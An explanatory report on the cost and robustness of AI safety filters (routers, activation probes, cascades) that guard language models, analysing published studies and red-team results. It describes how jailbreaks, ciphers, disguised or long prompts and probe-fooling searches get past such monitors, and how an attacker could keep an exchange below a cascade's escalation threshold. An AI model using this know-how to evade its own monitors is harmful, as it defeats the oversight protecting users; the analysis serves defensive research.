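| Small version alone | 67.0 | 0% |
| Large version alone | 70.5 | 100% |
| Ideal combination | 81.0 | 5.09% |

The ideal combination uses the large version's verdict only when that version alone is right. No operator could build it, because it requires knowing the correct label in advance, but it sets an upper limit on how well any method of choosing between the two versions can perform. Its lead of 10.5 points over the large version comes entirely from exchanges that the small version got right and the large one got wrong. The two versions therefore disagree on more than 5.09% of cases.

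SafeRoute is a router, a small neural network designed to approach this limit. To train it, Lee and colleagues ran both moderators on labelled examples and marked each case where only the large one was right. Because such cases were rare, they had a language model write seven paraphrases of every example and marked those in the same way. The router learned to predict the marks from the small moderator's internal state after processing the exchange. The small moderator has to compute this state anyway, so the router adds very little computation.

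Common alternatives to SafeRoute call the large moderator whenever the small one is uncertain. Lee and colleagues object that the small moderator may be uncertain about cases the large one would also get wrong, where calling the large one doesn't help. Across six test sets, SafeRoute averaged an F1 of 0.50 at identifying cases that needed the large moderator, compared with 0.35 for the best method based on uncertainty. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the large moderator, the scores were 0.53 and 0.36. SafeRoute did worse than the uncertainty method on one of the six sets, which OpenAI published.

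An F1 of 0.50 is far from ideal. A router would get that score if it caught half of the cases that needed the large moderator, and if half of the cases it sent there didn't need it. Even so, Lee and colleagues report that the whole system was much more accurate than the small Llama Guard and about as accurate as the large one, and that it added less delay than any of the uncertainty methods. With Granite Guardian, some uncertainty methods improved accuracy slightly more on two of the test sets, but they added more delay.

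The system saves a lot of computation if the router sends few cases to the large moderator. By the 2N rule, the average computation per case is proportional to 1 + 8e, where e is the share of cases sent. If e is 5%, the system uses about 18% of the computation that running the large moderator on every case would. If e is 20%, it uses about a third.

These results don't show how much a larger moderator helps against attackers, because many of the difficult cases seem to be merely ambiguous. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the small moderator wrongly flagged and the large one correctly passed. The larger moderator helped by avoiding a false alarm, not by stopping an attack.

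Some of the difficult cases were adversarial. On HarmBench, a test set that includes several kinds of jailbreak, SafeRoute called the large moderator most often for an attack that relies on persuasive language. It did so less often for a well-known automated attack, which Lee and colleagues suggest is because the small moderator had seen many examples of that attack during training. Unfamiliarity can thus make a case difficult for a small moderator, and more training data might help as much as more parameters.

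Lee and colleagues didn't test an attacker who revises prompts to fool both the small moderator and the router. They prove that the gap between SafeRoute and the ideal combination is at most a constant times the square root of the probability that the router chooses wrongly. That probability is an average over a given distribution of traffic, which an attacker can change by finding one prompt that the router misjudges and sending many more like it. The router also relies on the small moderator's internal state, so a harmful prompt that shows no sign of harm in that state may never reach the large moderator. When Lee and colleagues also gave the router information from the large moderator, the router became more accurate, but the system became slower than the large moderator alone.

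### Reasoning as another kind of size

Reasoning gives a moderator extra computation without extra parameters. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered the success rate of many text attacks on OpenAI's models, in some cases almost to zero. It helped much less against altered images, where the success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

One explanation, proposed by McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, is that extra computation helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attack. They argue that a model that can't make sense of an attacked input can't follow its safety instructions on it, however long it reasons. They tested this on models that read both images and text, none of which was a moderator.

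In one test, three models had to identify what was in 200 images altered to mislead them, choosing from 30 possible answers. The models had received different amounts of adversarial training, which here means training on altered images.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
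| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On unaltered images, reasoning improved all three models by roughly 10 to 12 points. On altered images, the model without adversarial training gained only 6.5 points, which didn't meet the team's standard for statistical significance. But with 200 images, the gap between gains of 6.5 and 11 points isn't strong evidence of a real difference.

McDonald and colleagues got a clearer result from another experiment, in which they counted how many steps an attacker with full access to a model needed to make it misdescribe an image. They then repeated a piece of text that contradicted the attacker's goal, so that the model used more computation on it. With five repetitions, the average number of steps rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with heavy adversarial training, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with none. A third model, with light adversarial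 training, gained little when the attacker could alter the image a lot. When the attacker could make only small changes, closer to those the model had trained on, its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2.

More parameters didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training. On a harder version of the image test with 1,000 possible answers, reasoning raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.0% to 18.0% and a 90-billion-parameter model's from 27.0% to 27.5%. Neither gain was statistically significant by the team's standard. In a separate test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the team adversarially trained the part that processes images.

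If the same holds for moderators, a larger or slower one will resist unfamiliar attacks only if its training has prepared it to interpret them. GuardReasoner's failure against the multi-turn attack in Wang and colleagues' tests fits this explanation, although they didn't test it. Results may also differ for text, since attackers can alter images in ways that have no close equivalent in text. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Without reasoning, the two adversarially trained models identified about 62% of them, compared with 69.5% for the model that had no adversarial training.

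### What disguise costs the attacker

Defenders of weaker filters can reply that a disguised request is also harder for the guarded model to handle. Having to decode the request first may make the model's answer worse, in which case an attacker who wants accurate technical help gains less from getting past the filter.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without judging dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. If B is the model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak, the loss is (B − J)/B. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% under a jailbreak has a loss of 50%.

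The loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack. Attacks that use another language model to rewrite the request caused some of the largest losses, while one that adds many example conversations caused very little. An attack's success at getting an answer was a poor predictor of the answer's quality.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models, using multiple-choice questions mainly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with no limit on its reasoning. Worse answers therefore provide less protection as models improve, which strengthens the case for a moderator nearly as capable as the model it guards. A more capable model can read more complicated disguises and has more ability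 left to answer the question.

The loss was larger on tasks that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on a set of difficult science questions and 12.0% on one that mostly tests knowledge. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Small losses also add up over a series of questions. If a project needs ten correct answers and the model normally gets each right 90% of the time, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A loss of 7.7% on each answer reduces that to about 16%, assuming that the mistakes are independent and the attacker can't check the answers.

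Some ciphers that got past Anthropic's classifier also made the guarded model much less accurate. One got through in 52% to 92% of attempts, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. All these figures come from Claude models answering harmless questions, so the drop in accuracy could be different for dangerous requests.

The reply fails against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the attack got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced the guarded models' accuracy by less than 5%. But it doesn't depend on a capability gap either, because it leaves the harmful question readable and adds text that misleads the classifier. A moderator could understand the question as well as the guarded model does and still let it through.

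## Probes that reuse the guarded model's own computation

A filter that reads the guarded model's activations depends less on its own ability to interpret a request. If the guarded model decodes a cipher, its activations should contain some trace of the decoded request, which a probe may learn to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites research by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

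### How a linear probe scores a token

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for it. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

The probe's score at token t is z_t = w · a_t + b, where a_t is the list of activations at that token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score can be any number, so the probe converts it to a probability of harm by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)), which gives 50% for a score of 0, 95% for 3 and 5% for −3. Training changes only w and b, not the guarded model.

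Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the activations from all layers, joined into one long list. With fewer layers, more attacks got through. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason: signs of harm can appear at different depths, so a probe that always reads the same layer may miss some. Their filter chooses which layers to read based on the text so far.

One unusual word can push up a single token's score, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. If 15 of them score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The high-scoring token alone would have given a probability above 99.9%. A harmful passage usually produces high scores over many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. Averaging over far fewer or far more tokens lets more attacks through. On live traffic,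 the team uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

### Stopping an answer while the model is writing it

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes two errors by filters that check an answer as it appears. They may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. According to *FreoStream* (2026), such filters tend to block harmless answers on sensitive subjects and miss jailbreaks because they have to judge an answer without the text that follows.

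Training data makes the problem harder because the labels usually apply to a whole exchange and don't show where the harm begins. One solution is to label every token. *Kelp* (2025) describes an earlier probe, the Streaming Content Monitor, that depends on such labels. The monitor's developers built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers to provide them. Cunningham and colleagues keep the whole-exchange labels and change how the probe learns from them.

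Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless text, and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm. A filter that did this would either interrupt many harmless answers or need a threshold so high that it missed real harm.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position in the exchange a different weight in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

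loss = Σ k_t × loss_t, where k_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

Here, z_t is the averaged score at position t, and loss_t is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The weights k_t add up to 1 and are largest where the probe is most confident of harm. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on those positions.

For example, if the three positions in a harmful exchange score −4, −4 and 3, the first two each get a weight of about 0.1% and the third gets 99.8%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. With equal weights, the first two positions would account for over 99% of the loss, and training would push up the probe's scores on harmless text.

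If an exchange with the same three scores is harmless throughout, the third position again gets nearly all the weight, but its high score is now a mistake, so the penalty is large. This matches what happens in use, where one confident false alarm can cut off a good answer.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the averaging and the weighted loss each helped the probe catch more attacks, and that using both worked best. Most test sets make it hard to tell whether a filter stops an answer at the right moment. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

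### What a probe costs

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so the number of operations it needs per token is twice the number of layers times the number of activations in each layer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations. By the 2N rule, a separate moderator with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

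Their dimensions for the model may be too small. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, list 62 layers for Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 activations in each, which gives about 667,000 operations. The separate moderator would still need 12,000 times as many. The difference between the two estimates hardly matters to the operator, since even 667,000 operations is about 0.001% of the guarded model's computation.

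These calculations assume that the guarded model is processing the text anyway. An operator who ran a large model only to obtain activations for a probe would use the compute of a full pass through that model and save nothing. The software that runs the model must also send the activations to the probe as the model produces them.

Training takes more resources than the formula implies because the activations take up a lot of space. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training than to save and reload them. Kramár and colleagues, who used only one layer, recommend saving them to disk.

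### Anthropic's test on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues trained an all-layer probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate exchange classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one fine-tuned from an internal model about a third of that size. They set the thresholds so that each filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

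The attacks came from red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to look for weaknesses in its system. In about 7,000 exchanges, they had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data.

The probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, doing better than the extra-small classifier and nearly as well as the small one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Most WildChat conversations probably have little to do with chemistry or biology, so a threshold set on them can look acceptable even when the filter blocks students and researchers.

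The true success rate may be higher than 1.4%. The team counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point, even after the user had seen something harmful, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the filters' performance.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier gave the best result. This pair let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the small and extra-small classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's ranking of the attacks by score agreed less with the small classifier's ranking than the extra-small classifier's ranking did. An attack that misleads either the probe or the small classifier is therefore less likely to mislead the other, and a high score from one can offset a low score from the other.

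Cunningham and colleagues tuned each filter's weight on the test set, which favours the combinations. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the tuning probably explains little of the gain. On the same data, they also tried running the small classifier only when the probe's score was high. This blocked more attacks than running the small classifier on everything and used about a hundredth of the computation. Anthropic later built its production system on the same idea.

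All of this evidence comes from a static attack set, so the red-teamers couldn't see the probe's verdicts on these exchanges and try again. If they had been working against separate classifiers, their attacks would exploit those classifiers' weaknesses, and the comparison would favour the probe. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), where the attacker searched for prompts with low probe scores, a probe on one model caught 65% of those prompts and a probe on another caught none.

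### Google DeepMind's test on cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts can look very similar to those of people who defend computer systems, so false alarms are hard to avoid. The probes use activations from one layer in the middle of the model, and only for the user's prompt, so the study doesn't test whether a probe can stop an answer partway through.

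Very long prompts were a particular problem. The team trained the probes on 3,175 short or multi-turn examples, then tested them on prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of a prompt that long, so it barely changes the average score. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

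A probe can instead use the highest score of any token, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. The team selected a compromise for further tests. This probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. Another type of probe did slightly better overall after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

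The team compared the probes with three Gemini models that were given written instructions to classify each prompt. Flash-Lite is the cheapest of the three, and Pro is the most expensive.

| | Flash | Pro | Selected probe | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 3.71% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.23% | 0.2% |
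| About security, single-turn | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| About security, multi-turn | 19.67% | 13.11% | 11.48% | 14.75% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Undisguised, short | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% | 11.37% |
| In long prompts | 6.06% | 13.42% | 3.03% | 55.41% |
| Multi-turn | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 27.41% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 10.64% | 2.41% | 10.64% |
| Disguised as stories | 20.65% | 33.87% | 42.46% | 41.76% |

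The selected probe's overall error is close to that of Flash and Pro and lower than Flash-Lite's, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. However, it missed twice as many of the disguised attacks as Flash.

The overall error hides this because the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The published figures fit a weighted average of the mean error rates in these three groups, with weights of 50, 5 and 2. For Flash, this gives (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57, or 2.04%. For the selected probe, it gives (50 × 0.97 + 5 × 16.5 + 2 × 9.1) / 57, or 2.62%, which matches the published 2.64% apart from rounding.

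The disguised attacks are one of five attack sets, so their miss rate has a weight of 1 in 57 in the overall error. The probe's miss rate on them is almost 22 percentage points higher than Flash's, but this adds only 0.38 points to its overall error. Flagging one percentage point more of the short ordinary prompts would have added more.

The effect is even clearer in an earlier version of the metric, which gave missed attacks a fifth of their later weight. With a threshold chosen for that version, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the disguised attacks but still had a lower overall error than Flash (0.88% compared with 1.32%). Kramár and colleagues changed the weighting because the miss rates were so high.

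Giving false alarms a large weight is reasonable because almost all traffic on a real service is harmless. But a filter can do well on such a metric while stopping few determined attackers, so the probe's near-tie with Flash is weak evidence that it is equally robust.

A variant of the selected probe did better on disguised attacks. When the team replaced the probe's ten-token averages with the highest individual scores, it missed 22.97% of these attacks, and its overall error fell to 2.50%. The team didn't select this version, because its results were much less certain. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than any of the three language models.

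### Why Pro missed more attacks than Flash

Pro, the more capable model, missed more attacks than Flash in all five attack sets, but it also flagged fewer harmless prompts in all four other sets. Pro seems to have had a higher threshold for flagging prompts, so these figures don't establish that it was worse at telling attacks from harmless requests.

The team could have tested this by comparing the models at the same false-positive rate, but the language models output only a verdict, without a score to set a threshold on. Changing the instructions had a similar effect to moving a threshold. The team tried nine sets of instructions, and none of the alternatives reduced both false alarms and missed attacks compared with the original.

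An operator who replaced Flash with Pro and kept the same instructions would have paid more and caught fewer attacks. A more capable moderator needs its own tuning before an operator can benefit from it.

### The "adaptive" attacks were rewritten only once

Kramár and colleagues call the disguised attacks "adaptive", but nobody revised them in response to the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once, as part of a story. To check that the rewritten request was still harmful, the team had an automated grader compare the guarded model's answer with the answer a model without safety training gave to the original request.

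The team first tried an adaptive method, in which an attacking model got up to ten turns and was told after each one whether it had got past the filter and whether the answer was harmful. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt from scratch, so the team kept only the first attempt. The test set therefore measures how well the filters handle one round of disguise by an attacker that couldn't make good use of feedback, and a more skilled attacker could do much better.

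An automated search for better instructions raised the attacking model's success rate from 20% to 26% per attempt, and a real attacker can make many attempts. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The team also combined the selected probe with Flash. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. At its best setting, the combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

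The combination could outperform Flash because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong, and those cases no longer reached Flash. But the margins of error overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance. The same weighted metric also doesn't measure how many disguised attacks the combination would miss.

An operator might have to switch between two settings at random to meet an exact budget. Kramár and colleagues advise caution, because an attacker could then resend the same prompt until the random choice of setting let it through. An operator who uses the setting with the lowest error does not need to switch at random.

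### Probes on a different task

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on conversations in which a bad answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or financial decisions. The study provides evidence on how well probes work with unfamiliar text, but it doesn't measure robustness to attackers, because most people who have such conversations mean no harm. They trained a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples that GPT-4o wrote, and tested it on six other datasets, most of them from real conversations or records.

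The probe separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using around a millionth of the computation. It did less well when false alarms had to be rare, catching 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models should make decisions alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. They see more promise in using a probe to choose which conversations a larger model should check.

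They also wrote about 100 prompts designed to mislead the probe. It wrongly flagged a harmless message about food delivery because the message included the word "emergency", and it could fail on requests that paired an ethical word with an unethical aim, such as "responsible money laundering". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. The team suggests that the guarded model may have misinterpreted what the user wanted. If so, a probe can repeat the guarded model's errors, and a separate moderator may be useful because it makes different ones.

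### Access to the guarded model

A probe works with the activations of one model, so an operator who changes the model will probably have to refit the probe. Refitting can take little data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe that detects whether a described situation breaks a rule. Ten pairs of examples were enough to refit it on nine models, and it remained almost as accurate after the models were fine-tuned. These figures don't measure accuracy under attack, and Anthropic's probe needed far more training data.

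A business that rents a closed model can't read its activations, so it has to rely on the provider's safeguards or pay for a separate moderator. An operator who runs an open model can read them, but so can anyone else who downloads it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are vulnerable to targeted attacks, which often require access to the model's internals. An attacker with a copy of the model could train a similar probe and find prompts that fool it before trying them on the real service.

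## Cascades that send only suspicious traffic to a large moderator

The first stage of a cascade chooses which exchanges a better moderator should check. A filter that raises too many false alarms to block users by itself can still do this job, because a flag at this stage adds some computation but doesn't refuse anyone. The first stage can therefore flag 10% of traffic even on a service where refusing 10% would be unacceptable.

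### The cost of a cascade

With stages that cost c1 and c2 per exchange and an escalation rate of e, a cascade costs c1 + e × c2 on average. Dividing by c2 gives the cost relative to running the large moderator on everything:

relative cost = c1/c2 + e

The cascade saves money as long as running the first stage on all traffic and the large moderator on the escalated share costs less than running the large moderator on everything. If the first stage escalated everything, the cascade would cost more than the large moderator alone, because the operator would pay for both.

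Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic. In the earlier one, the first stage is a small classifier that costs about a third as much to run as the second stage and escalates about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times as much as running the second stage on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43 of that cost, which is the 77% the team reports. Halving the escalation rate would only lower the relative cost to 0.38, so the operator has much more to gain from a cheaper first stage.

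The later cascade therefore starts with a probe, which uses almost no compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, for a relative compute of 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction the team reports.

With a probe as the first stage, nearly the whole cost depends on the escalation rate, which the operator doesn't fully control. If the rate rose from 5.5% to 11% because users started asking about a sensitive subject in the news, the cost would double. The same rise of 5.5 percentage points would add only 13% to the cost of the earlier cascade.

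The formula also gives the maximum escalation rate for a given budget. With a budget of B per exchange, e can be at most (B − c1)/c2. If B is 20% of the large moderator's cost, a first stage that costs a third as much as the large moderator exceeds the budget, but an operator could use a probe as the first stage and escalate 20% of traffic.

The operator still has to decide which exchanges to escalate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025), which examines how best to combine several monitors on a limited budget. The Anthropic team used a simpler rule, escalating every exchange whose score exceeds a threshold, and then paid people to attack the resulting system. SafeRoute is a router designed to predict which cases the large moderator would correct.

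### Attacks that never reach the large moderator

A plain cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Its recall is therefore r1 × r2, where r1 is the share of attacks that the first stage escalates and r2 is the share of those that the second stage flags. If r1 is 95% and r2 is 90%, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks. Even a perfect large moderator could only raise this to 95%, because the first stage doesn't escalate the other 5%.

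The two stages' false-positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade refuses 0.1% of harmless traffic. The large moderator can therefore use a lower threshold than if it judged all traffic alone, and so catch more of the attacks that reach it. If the first stage misses few attacks, the cascade can catch more attacks than the large moderator would alone at the same false-positive rate. The benefit is smaller when both stages tend to flag the same harmless text, because the first stage then escalates the harmless exchanges that the large moderator is most likely to get wrong.

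For the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming data. This is sensible, but the data contains only attacks already found, so a new kind of attack may score below the threshold.

The later cascade has two features that make an attack harder. The probe keeps scoring the exchange while the guarded model writes, so an attacker has to keep its score low throughout the answer as well as in the prompt. And for escalated exchanges, the final score combines both stages:

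final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose an attack fools the classifier, which gives it a score of −2, but the probe gives it a 4. The final score is 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% probability of harm, so the system may still block the attack. But if an attack keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the classifier never runs and can't correct the mistake.

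### Anthropic's filters of 2025

Sharma and colleagues (2025) had people attack one system and measured the running costs of another. Both systems ran a prompt filter and an answer filter on all traffic, so neither was a cascade.

The first system was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team adapted its filters from the same model, so the filters were as large as the model they guarded. About 183 people actively attacked the system, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

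None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine answered more than six questions to that standard. Sharma and colleagues think even this overstates the attackers' success, because the best reports mostly exploited the grading, which could award points to long, rambling answers that weren't much use. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and blocking attacks is much easier for a filter that refuses so much.

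One further report, which seemed to answer all ten questions, depended on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer filter had flagged the text. Cunningham and colleagues also found that such errors can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system. A cascade has more parts than a single moderator, so these errors can occur in more places.

Sharma and colleagues then built the Haiku filters, which had a lower overhead of 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. With these filters, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model without filters. The attempts used techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, but the set of attempts was static.

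The team also trained Haiku filters on the same subject as the prototype and ran them on a sample of prompts from the red-teaming. The Haiku filters let through fewer attacks than the prototype's filters and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues caution that the red-teamers hadn't targeted these filters. The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested the expensive prototype, while the cheaper filters had passed only automated tests.

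In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data. At a fixed false-positive rate, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. Among prompt filters, the larger ones also lost less of their recall when attacks used techniques missing from the training data.

At equal robustness, larger classifiers also generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. The Haiku filters wrongly flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a test for graduate students and experts, but only 1.50% of easier chemistry questions from another test. Sharma and colleagues suggest that telling difficult chemistry from weapons work requires knowledge that a small classifier may lack.

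This comparison is stronger evidence for large moderators than most, because the team changed only the classifiers' size. But it used recorded and generated attacks, so it doesn't show how much longer a person would need to break the larger classifiers.

### Four systems and where the savings came from

Further testing of the 2025 design revealed attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces and others that disguised the answer. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find versions that reduced answer quality less, so they developed three new systems and compared them with their own version of the 2025 design.

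| System | Moderators | Guarded model | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Prompt filter from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller answer filter | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier from Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Extra-small classifier, then one from Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
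| Production-grade | Probe, then a classifier from Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs are expressed as percentages of the last-generation system's cost, not of the guarded model's. If the last-generation system still added 23.7% to the cost of the guarded model, the production-grade system would add about 0.8%.

The exchange classifier takes more compute than the previous generation because a Haiku-sized model reads the answers as well as the prompts. The team built it without special training by letting the existing prompt filter keep reading as the answer appeared.

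The paper's summary compares the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The improvement is much smaller against the team's own version of the last-generation system, which refused 0.073%. The production-grade system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Small differences may mean little, because the team measured the rates in different periods. It measured the production-grade system's rate during a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter judges real traffic without affecting users. Some of the flagged requests were probably real attacks, so not all of these refusals were mistakes.

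The cost fell by a factor of 43 from the exchange classifier to the production-grade system. The cascade and the probe account for only part of this reduction, because the systems also differ in the age of their models and in their engineering. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier, run alone on all traffic, would have cost a third as much as the old exchange classifier. The two-stage cascade cut the exchange classifier's cost by a factor of 5.4, so screening with a small classifier contributed a factor of only 5.4/3, or 1.8. Replacing that small classifier with a probe cut the cost by a further factor of about 8.

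The cost formula implies that screening cuts costs by a factor of 2.3 (1/0.43), more than the published 1.8. Either the published figures are loosely rounded or the cascade has costs that the formula leaves out.

An operator who already runs a modern, well-engineered moderator would therefore probably cut the bill by a factor of about 14 by adding a probe in front, according to the published figures, or 18 according to the formula, rather than 43. Both estimates are well short of the hundredfold saving that the team found on recorded attacks, which would require an escalation rate of about 1%.

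### Testing whether the cheapest system is the most robust

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production-grade system is both the most robust and the cheapest of the four. If so, operators face no trade-off between cost and robustness, at least among these designs.

The team paid red-teamers to attack each system with eight questions about the same kinds of weapons as before. It counted a high-risk break whenever one attack got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because some systems received far more attacks than others, the team compared breaks per query.

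The intervals in the table below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that breaks follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Each interval contains the underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

| System | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
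| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the oldest and newest systems directly. Between them they had 14 breaks, and the production-grade system received 198,000 of their 893,000 queries, or about 22%. If the two were equally robust, each break would have had a 22% chance of falling on the production-grade system. The probability that it would get at most one of the 14 is

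0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A result this favourable to the newer system would occur by luck about one time in seven, and researchers usually require one in twenty or less. The same calculation for the production-grade system and the two-stage cascade gives 0.51, or about one in two, so the red-teaming provides no real evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

The evidence is better for reading prompts and answers together, which all three newer systems do. They had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the last generation, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, the counts support this change, which made moderation more expensive, more than they support the changes that made it cheaper.

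More testing could have settled the question. If the production-grade system had received 695,000 queries, as many as the last generation did, and had four breaks, the probability of that result occurring by chance would have been about 0.02.

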